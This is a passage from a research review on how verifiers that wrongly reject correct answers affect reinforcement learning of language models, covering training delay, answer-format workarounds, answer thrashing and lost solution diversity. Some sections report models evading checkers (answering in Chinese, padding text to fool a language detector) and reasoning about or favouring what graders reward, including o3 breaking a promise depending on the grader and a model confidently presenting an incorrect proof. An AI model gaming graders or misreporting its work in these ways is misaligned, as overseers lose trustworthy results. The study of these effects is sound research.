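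Training withstood grading errors in this experiment partly because the errors never affected the formatting penalty, which always took 0.25 points from a response without a properly marked code block. Even when the grader reversed half of all groups, which removes the information about correctness, the best score rose from 0.49 before training to 0.60. Some of the gains at lower error rates must therefore also come from better formatting instead of better programming.

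### Real checkers

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models with GRPO, then had larger language models regrade the rollouts. On average, about 20% of all rollouts were correct but had received a zero from the checker. Since some rollouts were wrong, the checker must have rejected more than 20% of the correct ones.

The damage was greatest early in training, when the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems. Regrading reduced that figure to 35%, so on about 15% of problems the policy had found a correct answer and learned nothing from it. The gap narrowed later, but by the end of training about half the problems had produced at least one wrongly rejected rollout. Xu and colleagues attribute the growth of this share to the policy trying more varied answer formats, but the share is cumulative, so it could not have fallen.

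The main experiment compared the rule-based checker alone with the checker plus TinyV, a small judge model that reviews only the answers the checker rejects.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
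| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

For the first model, HardVerify-Math accounts for about 95% of the total gain. Xu and colleagues built this set from 250 questions whose answers are hard for a rule to check, and graded the responses with a language model. On the other three tests, the differences are small and inconsistent. The wrong rejections therefore seem to have lowered the policy's performance mainly on the kinds of question where they occurred.

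Xu and colleagues chose training problems on which they had already seen wrong rejections, so the effect is probably larger than it would be on an ordinary dataset. But they graded the other three tests with the same rule-based checker used in training. If the model trained with TinyV gave more correct answers in forms that the checker rejects, its measured advantage on those tests would be smaller than its real one.

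Huang and colleagues' results cover more subjects. Their policy was also Qwen2.5-7B, trained with eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty. Math-Verify checked the answers, and a judge model reviewed its rejections. The rejection rates in the table come from a separate test on a stronger model's answers.

| Training questions | Correct answers rejected, checker alone | Correct answers rejected, with judge | Score, checker alone | Score, with judge |
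|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 6.5% | 3.2% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 12.3% | 2.4% | 58.7% | 60.6% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 53% | not reported | 41.4% | 45.0% |

The first two rows give averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The judge removed about three times as many wrong rejections on Skywork-OR1 as on DeepScaleR, but the improvement was slightly smaller. This may be because it matters which answers the checker rejects, as well as how many. The difference could also be due to chance. Huang and colleagues compared the best checkpoint of each run and do not report how much the results vary between repeated runs, and the gap on GPQA-Diamond is only about seven of 198 questions.

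They also report that the gap on DeepScaleR persisted with more training, and conclude that computing power alone cannot replace a better grader. This is some of the most direct evidence for a lasting loss, because a gap caused only by slower training should shrink as training continues.

### When a delay looks like a loss

A delay can last so long that it is hard to tell from a permanent loss. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and the grader rejects 20% of correct answers at random but accepts no wrong ones. If training speed were proportional to J, the policy would need 25% more steps. Solving Rad and colleagues' full equation numerically gives much longer delays.

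| Accuracy with a perfect grader | Accuracy after the same number of steps with the errors | Steps needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.7 times as many |
| 99% | 97% | 2.9 times as many |
| 99.9% | 99% | 8 times as many |

The policy eventually catches up, as the theory predicts, but a developer who stops both runs when the clean one reaches 95% will find the other about five points behind. The calculation covers a single problem and assumes large groups and no KL penalty, so it cannot predict a benchmark score. It does show that random errors can lower the score at the end of a fixed-length run even if they only slow training.

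*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested that claim by giving the policy more rollouts per question. The accuracy gap persisted, and each increase in compute helped less than the one before. The study concludes that a better grader and more compute are not interchangeable.

Sampling more rollouts per group is different from training for more steps. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, a larger group makes each update less erratic but doesn't change its average direction or strength, which depend on the error rates. Larger groups also make it rarer for all rewards to be equal, but they do not remove the slowdown. The theory predicts that a gap would remain if the number of steps stayed the same. For developers, the result still suggests that larger groups are a poor way to compensate for a faulty grader, but it does not show that longer training would fail.

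Xu and colleagues' mathematical argument is also about speed. They prove, under some assumptions, that the policy changes less at each step when the grader wrongly rejects answers. The proof does not establish that the final policy is worse.

### Errors that return to the same questions

If a grader rejects 20% of correct answers at random, a policy that keeps solving a problem will soon be rewarded for it. Another grader could have the same error rate but reject every correct answer the policy gives to a fifth of the questions and none to the rest. The policy then gets no reward on that fifth, and can improve on it only by learning from the other questions or by finding a form of the answer that the grader accepts.

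The theory that wrong rejections only slow training assumes random errors, so it does not fit a grader whose errors are systematic, even if the false-negative rate is the same. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and note that they did not test persistent blind spots. Rad and colleagues also used random errors, flipping each grade independently. Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used real checkers, whose errors are systematic.

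Gupta and Joshi's survey resolves the conflict in much the same way, concluding that random errors mostly delay learning, while errors tied to particular inputs gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect. They also cite an experiment in which wrong rejections across a whole domain caused accuracy to level off.

Wrong answer keys are another persistent error, and the harm grows with their number. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from Zhu and Kang in which wrong keys, taken from a model's own wrong answers, lowered the score by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the keys and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. These losses don't directly measure the harm from false negatives, because a wrong key also rewards wrong answers.

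Another comparison by Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 DeepScaleR questions chosen because their answers are easy to check, and the model scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math. When they trained it on harder-to-check questions instead, it scored 58.6% with the faulty checker and 68.7% with TinyV. Leaving out questions that a checker handles badly may therefore do more harm than keeping them, at least for performance on similar questions. The two datasets differ in other ways, so answer format may not explain the whole gap.

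### Which direction of error costs more

Experimental results also conflict on whether wrong rejections do more harm than wrong acceptances. Rad and colleagues found that wrong acceptances did more damage at the same J. The study of grade-school problems found that accuracy fell faster with wrong rejections, and it recommends reducing them.

Rad and colleagues connect their result to how fast errors disappear late in training, but that part of their theory predicts the opposite, because wrong rejections slow the final stage. The standard deviation of the rewards explains the result better. GRPO divides by it, so at a given J, learning is faster with the grader whose rewards vary less. If the policy is usually wrong, a grader whose only errors are wrong rejections gives almost every response a zero, so its rewards vary little. If the policy is usually right, a grader whose only errors are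 wrong acceptances gives almost every response a one, so its rewards also vary little.

Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances slow learning equally when the policy is right half the time. With J = 0.7, a policy that is right 10% of the time learns at 82% of the normal speed if the grader makes only wrong rejections, and at 43% if it makes only wrong acceptances. For a policy that is right 90% of the time, the speeds are 43% with only wrong rejections and 82% with only wrong acceptances.

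Rad and colleagues' model started at 12.8% accuracy. At that accuracy, the formula predicts 52% of normal training speed for the grader that rejected 70% of correct programs and 23% for the one that accepted 70% of wrong programs. The actual improvements were 40% and 23% of the normal improvement. But the formula is only a rough guide. It also predicts 52% for the grader with J = 0.7, which achieved 73%. Grade-school problems are much easier, so the policies in the other study were probably right more often, which would make wrong rejections the more damaging error. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the two kinds of error on easy and hard problems with the same model.

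Plesner and colleagues' work has also been used as evidence that precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, matters more than recall. Gupta and Joshi cite it as advising developers to put precision first. Plesner and colleagues now state that their experiments cannot establish such a preference.

First, its main test of unequal error rates treated the two directions almost identically. For each group of responses, the grader decided at random whether to reject all correct work and whether to accept all wrong work. If it did only one of these, every response got the same grade and the group provided no training signal. If it did both, all the grades were reversed. Swapping the two error rates does not change the chances of these outcomes, so any difference between the results is almost certainly due to chance. When wrong rejections were the more common error, the score was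 higher with rates of 5% and 50% (0.896 against 0.878) but lower with 15% and 50% (0.860 against 0.886).

The second comparison used two judge models in place of the tests. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests, while training with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct work, but the smaller one had lower precision. Precision also falls when the policy produces fewer correct programs, so the poor training run could partly explain the smaller judge's lower precision. Each judge graded only its own policy's work, in a single run.

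These calculations don't apply to wrong acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi found that such errors can make training collapse even if they are rare at the start, whereas a policy gains nothing by triggering wrong rejections.

### Penalties, clipping and the choice of model

A KL penalty can make the performance loss from random errors permanent, so it may help explain the largest losses. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, which used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. The penalty cannot explain the loss in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which did not use one.

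El Mansouri and colleagues also left out clipping, which limits the size of each update. Restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noisy grading by about six points, so some of the damage came from the training method. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, clipping has almost no effect on the average direction of learning as long as updates are small. Clipping also doesn't explain why Plesner's and Huang's teams reached different findings, since both used the same clipping limits.

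The outcome depends on the model more than the theory predicts. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the grades reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with no grading errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. J was then 0.4, for which the theory predicts slower learning but not collapse. The two models are nearly the same size, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

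It is risky to generalise from the survey's training studies, because 44 of the 46 use a Qwen model and few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen models can also improve when the grades contain no information. The survey reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

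Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the benchmark was in Qwen's original training data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If many of the test problems were in a model's training data, its score may depend little on how well the grader works. MATH-500 is one of the benchmarks on which Xu and colleagues found only a one-point difference, so wrong rejections could do more harm on problems that were not in the training data.

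## What do models learn from being marked wrong when they are right?

Models learn to avoid whatever the grader rejects. When it rejects a notation or a language, they switch to another. Their accuracy usually recovers, but they keep the new style. When the answer key is wrong, a model can memorise the wrong answer and keep giving it even after working out the right one. Models also reason more about graders as training goes on, but nobody appears to have tested whether wrong rejections cause this.

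### Changing the format to satisfy the checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied grading errors that depend on how a model writes its response, so the model can avoid them by writing differently. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo model with 7 billion on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate the exact answers, so the researchers could control every grading error.

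Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 new sums per step and four rollouts per sum. In one run, the checker rejected correct answers if the response used the LaTeX command that puts a formula on its own line, which was the most common formatting habit in training with an accurate checker. In another run, the checker rejected correct answers if the response lacked that command. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

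| Checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers that use the command | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the command | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |

When the checker rejected the command, the models stopped using it. From then on the checker made few mistakes, and OLMo's final score was only half a point lower than with an accurate checker. A model cannot avoid random errors this way, and rejecting half of all correct answers at random lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points. A systematic error can therefore do less harm than a random one if the model can easily stop triggering it.

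Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors delay training without much effect on final accuracy. Their Qwen results fit this conclusion better than their OLMo results. However, the training schedule reduced the learning rate towards zero by step 500, so the results do not show how far OLMo would have caught up in a longer run.

OLMo's loss of 8.9 points when the checker required the command is harder to explain. Perhaps the untrained model seldom used the command, so few of its early correct answers earned a reward. But models trained with an accurate checker also move towards this format, so the requirement should have become easier to meet during training.

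### Giving up English

In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer that a language-detection program classified as English, which at the start was nearly all of the models' correct answers. If one rollout in a hundred was not in English and a fifth of those were correct, only about one rollout every two steps would earn a reward. But that rollout would get an advantage of +1.73 if the other three in its group earned nothing, so even a few such successes could start to change the policy.

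Qwen learned to get past the checker by answering in Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repetitive English words that made the checker misclassify the text. Accuracy then rose, though after a longer delay than with the rejected format.

Neither change improved the arithmetic. A person who asked the trained Qwen model a question in English could get a correct answer with the working in Chinese, and OLMo's responses contained words that served only to evade the detector. A developer who tracked only final-answer accuracy would see a slow start followed by a recovery, and could miss both changes.

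The workaround can also determine how much harm another grading fault does. Egashira and colleagues used a grader that rejected English responses and accepted any other response containing the word "Certainly", right or wrong. Qwen's switch to Chinese kept it from using the word, so its training was only delayed. OLMo's accuracy collapsed under the same grader.

The delay from rejected formats also appeared with two other training algorithms, an instruction-tuned Qwen model, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, all of these experiments used the same kind of arithmetic and rejected answers for their format, and none tested a grader that rejects a method. If a grader rejected its method for a short sum, a model could probably switch from adding left to right to adding the positive numbers first, but it might know only one way to solve a hard problem.

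### Style penalties that developers choose

Some developers deliberately mark down correct answers for their style. DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tended to mix languages in its reasoning. Its developers added a language-consistency reward based on the share of words in the intended language. They reported a small loss of accuracy, which they accepted because people found the reasoning easier to read.

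This reward measures something the developers wanted, so it is not a grading error, but it has a similar effect on a group of rollouts. A correct solution that switches languages gets a lower advantage than an equally correct one in a single language. The loss of accuracy suggests that mixing languages sometimes helped the model, or at least that avoiding it interfered with learning.

Format requirements can do more harm. SimpleRL-Zoo (2025) applied reinforcement learning to base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and found that rigid format rewards hampered exploration in the weaker ones. A weak model may solve a problem but leave the answer out of the required box. If the grader penalises the missing box, training discourages the correct solution and favours boxed responses, including wrong ones. The model can then settle on a narrow way of responding before it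 has tried many approaches.

Later results suggest that the harm varies between models. Requiring the LaTeX command lowered OLMo's score by 8.9 points in Egashira and colleagues' experiment but lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by only half a point. A format penalty even helped in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. Such a penalty is probably most useful when a model can already solve the problems but presents its answers badly.

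### Answer thrashing

When the answer key is wrong, the right answer conflicts with the reward however the model formats it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing" during training, in which the model goes back and forth between two answers. In the published example, the problem is to find the area of a triangle. The correct answer is 24, but training had rewarded 48 more highly.

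The model repeatedly calculates 24 and then writes 48. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident", tries to correct the answer, and writes 48 again. At one point it attributes the problem to a demon. Its final solution derives an area of 24 in one line and gives 48 as the boxed answer in the next.

Training with GRPO could produce such a split, although Anthropic does not say that it used this algorithm. Suppose the answer key wrongly lists 48. Seven of eight rollouts calculate 24 and report it, while the eighth calculates 24 but mistakenly writes 48. The mistaken rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. Training then makes every token of the mistaken rollout more likely, including the correct calculation. Problems with accurate keys would also keep rewarding correct geometry, so the model could learn the wrong answer to this problem without losing the ability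 to solve it.

Anthropic's measurements of the model's internal activity support the idea that it had memorised the answer 48. Researchers traced which features, or recurring patterns of activity in the network, contributed to the answer. One feature promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. For one token of the problem statement, its description included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". These measurements come from a single transcript and don't show how the model came to memorise the answer.

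Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect training labels, but later found that it had other causes too. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from later in 2026, Anthropic reports that the model also thrashed over variable names in code, repeatedly typing one name while trying to write another. Anthropic now attributes thrashing more broadly to memorised sequences. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that early versions of a safeguard that changed Mythos 5's capabilities while it was running also caused similar behaviour. Thrashing can therefore be a reason to check an answer key, but it does not prove that the key is wrong.

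Anthropic estimates that the behaviour occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts and was around 70% less frequent in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%, or one transcript in 3,000. Wrong answer keys are far more common than that in some datasets, so most of them probably do harm without causing any visible conflict. For example, a model might simply give 48 with a plausible derivation, which would attract less attention.

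Anthropic also looked for internal signs of emotion, though these measurements cannot establish whether a model experiences anything. In Opus 4.6, a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress. It was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, roughly 15 times the estimated rate of thrashing. In Mythos Preview, on average across 40 examples, representations of stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer and stayed high until it recovered, while representations of calm and contentment fell.

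Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right output, but it occasionally gave up and returned something empty, such as a list with no items. Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and does not expect it to occur often outside training. Anthropic has sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix badly framed training tasks.

A model can also get stuck on a task that no correct response can satisfy. In another example from Anthropic, Mythos Preview received an algebraic inequality that was impossible to prove. It soon identified the problem as underspecified but kept trying, and eventually set the free variables to zero, which left only a trivial case. After 56 rounds of work on this approach, it confidently presented an incorrect proof. A grader that gives credit only for a proof would encourage such behaviour, but Anthropic does not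 report whether that was the cause.

### Remembering the wrong answer

Other work suggests that wrong answers learned in this way can persist. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that when reinforcement learning rewards a model's own false answers, the model memorises them. Models retained the false answers they memorised early in training while learning new ones. Once training had reinforced a false answer, they were also less likely to choose an option to abstain over that answer.

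Memorisation was stronger on harder questions, possibly because GRPO gives accepted responses a larger advantage when few rollouts pass.

The effect on abstention did not appear consistently on a separate set of questions. The study is therefore evidence that training can entrench particular false answers, but not that a few such answers make a model overconfident in general. It also examined the effect of rewarding wrong answers, not of rejecting right ones.

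### Reasoning about the grader

When the answer key is wrong, a model can get more reward by predicting the key than by solving the task. Training with many such errors might teach a model to predict what the grader rewards instead of working out what is true. The available evidence supports part of this idea.

OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) examines a stage of reinforcement learning used to make the o3 model more capable, before any safety training. During this stage, the model's written reasoning increasingly referred to rewards, hidden tests and oversight that the task had not mentioned. The increase appeared in tests of both capability and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). It also appeared where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain it. OpenAI has seen the same trend in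 more recent training runs.

Such reasoning does not always change what a model does. In one test, o3's reasoning mentioned oversight more often as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Such reasoning is also rare in ordinary use: OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses.

A later paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact Python construction, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of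 the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points towards what the grader rewards.

The gap was larger in late versions of o3 than in early versions from the same kind of training. Changes were much smaller in comparisons where the user, the company's leadership and an invented EU law conflicted with each other. This suggests the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to instructions in general.

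In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. Again, whether the late version kept the promise depended much more on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded. In another example, a user asked for a random odd number while stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* similarly found that a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions during training.

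The measured effects on Claude were mostly on style. Anthropic studied another version of Mythos 5 on coding tasks, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. Representations of being graded became more common during training, usually without the model mentioning grading in its text. The tool can invent details, so Anthropic checked its results with a second method.

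When they then suppressed these representations, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, praised its own conduct or announced that it was following instructions. Its reward also fell, which suggests that the graders had been rewarding these habits. The researchers saw little change in the content of the solutions, although they did not measure this systematically. The habits also became less common when they made the training prompts look more like real use. Awareness of the grader fell only modestly, however, so awareness cannot be the whole explanation.

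None of these experiments varied how often the grader rejected correct work. Training with a perfectly accurate grader could also teach a model to think about grading, since every reward comes from a grader, and so could rewarding wrong answers or a particular style. Anthropic found the most awareness of graders on coding tasks where it saw a high risk that the model would exploit a judge. This suggests that undeserved rewards are at least as likely a cause as wrong rejections.

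Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of one model on the same problems with three different graders: one that is accurate, one that rejects some correct answers, and one that accepts some wrong ones. Højmark and colleagues' test could then measure how responsive each copy had become to the grader. If wrong rejections are a cause, the copy whose grader rejected correct answers should show a larger gap than the copy with the accurate grader.

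## Do wrong rejections make models' solutions less diverse?

Wrong rejections probably make solutions less diverse if the grader keeps rejecting the same method, but no experiment appears to have tested this directly. The effect is hard to isolate because, in several experiments, training with accurate graders also left models with fewer ways of solving a problem. A study would have to show that wrong rejections cause a further loss.

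### How variety shrinks under an accurate grader

If a grader rewards all correct answers equally, a policy gets no extra reward for producing more than one of them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any policy with all its probability on correct answers maximises the RLVR objective. For the dice question, a policy that always uses remainders gets an average reward of 1, and so does a policy that uses remainders half the time and counts rolls the other half.

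Since the reward does not favour either policy, the sampling process determines which one training produces. As in Rad and colleagues' model, training reinforces the solutions that the policy already samples most, and eventually the rarer ones stop appearing. For two correct solutions with probabilities π_1 and π_2, Lochab and colleagues give the expected change in log(π_1/π_2) at each update as

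η · A⁺ · K · (π_1 − π_2)

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage of a correct rollout and K the number of rollouts. Suppose 37.5% of rollouts use remainders correctly and 12.5% count rolls correctly, a gap of 25 points. Once the shares reach 45% and 5%, the gap is 40 points and the log-ratio grows 1.6 times as fast. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, and the other groups cannot reinforce it.

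Lochab and colleagues also found that one correct solution can come to dominate even if it wasn't more likely at the start. In a small simulation, a policy that began with equal probabilities for three correct outputs settled on one of them at random.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) explains the loss of diversity differently. It shows that an ideal update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. Real updates rely on a limited number of samples, and the resulting noise tends to narrow the distribution over time. The researchers tested part of this theory by giving every response a reward of −1. The theory predicts that this reduces variety in the long run, through rare but large drops, even though penalising common responses most often might seem to even out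 the probabilities. Such drops occurred in the experiment.

### ModeBench

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several correct solutions. Its grader is a program that checks each answer and identifies its mode. The table describes the five kinds of problem and gives the average number of known modes at the easiest level.

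| Domain | Task | Two correct answers differ in mode if | Known modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Finish colouring a network so that linked points have different colours | The colours differ | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Reach a target such as 18 from 3, 6 and 9 | The calculations differ, as with 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a function that finds a factor of each of four numbers | The functions return different factors | 229 |
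| MathIR | Choose steps that solve a linear equation | The steps produce different intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | The sets of ingredients differ | 18 |

In Countdown and MathIR, the modes are different routes to the same result, so these two domains come closest to measuring variety of method. For example, a model can get from x/2 − 9 = −1 to x = 16 by adding 9 to both sides and then doubling, or by doubling first and then adding 18. The prompts ask for an answer without an explanation, so the benchmark does not measure variety in written reasoning.

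Counting the different correct answers in a sample would be a poor measure of variety, because a model that became more accurate would also tend to find more of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead use the chance that two randomly chosen correct answers differ in mode. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use mode c, this pairwise diversity is

1 − Σ q_c²

The diversity of correct solutions can be measured as 1 − Σ q_c², where q_c is the share of correct solutions that use method c. If 75% of correct dice solutions use remainders and 25% use counting, the diversity is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.375. It would be 0.5 if the two methods were equally common and 0 if every solution used the same one. The effective number of methods is 1 / Σ q_c², which is 1.6 here.

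d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and two related update rules, running each rule five times in each domain. Pairwise diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the rules, it did so for as few as 22.

A separate analysis counted how many correct modes beyond the first a model found in eight attempts. The average fell by 98–99% for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 42–72% for two larger models. Accuracy did not consistently fall with it. For the smallest model, making sampling more random after training restored almost none of the lost variety.

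### Concentration in frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models solved nearly all the problems, apart from Python tasks that Claude Opus 5 refused, but used an average of only 1.17 to 1.47 effective modes. On the hardest Graph problems in this test, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct. Two correct answers to the same problem were identical 95.1% of the time, compared with about 19% if the model had used all the colourings equally.

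Drawing more samples helped little. In 512 attempts at each Python problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found on average one to four of several hundred sets of factors. But different models tend to converge on different solutions. Four answers from each of two models contained more modes on average than eight answers from one.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration, because d'Aliberti and colleagues could test the models only after training. The prompts also affect diversity. After guidance about the order of operations was removed from the MathIR prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 0.9 more modes in eight correct answers.

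### Does lost variety reduce accuracy?

Two recent papers link a loss of variety in models' solutions to worse performance, through different mechanisms, although a model that always solves a problem the same way can still solve it every time.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with five standard methods. Accuracy on problems from the 2026 AIME competition rose, then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to "strategy collapse". They define two responses as sharing a strategy if training on either makes the other more likely and training on other responses affects both similarly. On MATH-500, groups of responses defined this way roughly matched recognisable solution methods.

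Their argument combines two theorems. The first is that training concentrates probability on a single strategy for each problem. The second is that a model with accuracy P on N problems needs a number of usable strategies at least proportional to

m · N^(P − γ)

where m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem starts with. The term γ is the share of problems for which some response gives an answer that is correct for a different problem. As training removes strategies, their number eventually falls below this minimum, and accuracy can no longer hold. On GPQA, where every question has the same four answer letters, γ is close to 1 and the formula sets almost no minimum. Strategies could therefore become concentrated there without a collapse in accuracy, which is how Huang, Xu and Li explain why GPQA was an exception.

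They also developed a warning index that measures how similarly the responses in a group would change the model. The index rose before accuracy dropped. This fits their explanation but does not rule out another cause, such as unstable updates that both make the responses more alike and damage the model.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe a slower decline. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 epochs on a set of competition problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model did about as well with a single attempt per problem, but it left more problems unsolved after 256 attempts.

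Yuan and colleagues attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it still concentrates probability on the most common solutions. When they trained only on problems with no correct rollouts, pass@256 on two difficult benchmarks rose above the untrained model's. Training only on problems with more correct rollouts led to progressively larger declines.

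If overtraining is the cause, stopping early should help. With a related training method, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on one benchmark from 77.9% to 79.4%, still below the untrained model's 80.9%. But pass@1 fell from 38.9% to 36.0%.

A pair of ModeBench runs suggests that a model can sometimes avoid a sudden collapse without varied solutions. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate within eight attempts at MathIR problems rose from 23% to 37%, then fell to zero. A matching run that also rehearsed stored solutions reached 74% and avoided the collapse, though it used almost exclusively one route per problem, with a pairwise diversity of only 0.017. This is only one pair of runs, and ModeBench's definition of modes differs from Huang, Xu and Li's definition of strategies.

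### What wrong rejections could add

In Rad and colleagues' equations, random rejections slow training but don't change the relationship between accuracy and variety. After the same number of steps, a model trained with random rejections should therefore be less accurate than one trained with a perfect grader, but its solutions should be more varied. Comparing the models at that point could give the false impression that grading errors protect variety. Comparing them at equal accuracy would avoid this.

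If the grader rejects one correct method more often than the others, the same equations predict that this method eventually disappears. Diversity may rise before it falls if the rejected method was the most common. Suppose a grader often rejects remainder solutions, which begin as 75% of the correct ones. As counting solutions become more common, pairwise diversity rises from 0.375 to 0.5 at an even split, then falls towards zero. Since an accurate grader also leads to a single method in this model, the rejections mainly affect which method survives and how quickly the others disappear.

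Wrong rejections may reduce variety most on problems the policy already solves almost every time, because GRPO penalises a single rejected rollout most heavily there. Such problems become common late in training. In Yuan and colleagues' run, the share of problems with at least seven of eight rollouts accepted rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

The redistribution of probability after a penalty adds to the problem. Zhu and colleagues considered it a strength, but *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as harmful over many updates. Rewards for a common solution first make its alternatives rare. When the common solution later fails, most of the probability it loses goes to other common tokens, so the rare alternatives don't recover.

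Wang, Li and colleagues estimated what a model could lose by following only its preferred path. They compared a Qwen model's predictions with reference solutions to 1,000 problems. The model's first choice for the next token matched the reference 83.8% of the time, and one of its top eight choices matched 97.5% of the time. They treat the roughly 16% of tokens that the first choice missed as lost valid reasoning, but much of this could be different wording for the same step. Their analysis concerns penalties for real mistakes, but wrongly rejecting a correct solution updates the model in the same way.

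The evidence from actual grading errors is about how solutions are formatted. The models that Egashira and colleagues trained stopped using a formatting command that the grader rejected, but the experiment did not measure how many solution methods the models still used.

ModeBench could test this directly because its grader identifies modes. A researcher could train one model with the normal grader and another with a version that rejects one valid mode, then compare both models using the normal grader. The comparison must use an accurate grader because diversity measures count only accepted answers. For example, if a policy uses remainders 75% of the time and counting 25%, and the grader rejects every counting solution, the policy's measured diversity will be zero even before any training.

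The same problem can affect pass@k. Yuan and colleagues note that strict answer-format rules may disadvantage methods that encourage varied output. They therefore accepted a response if any boxed expression in it matched the answer key, which raised the untrained model's scores on every benchmark.

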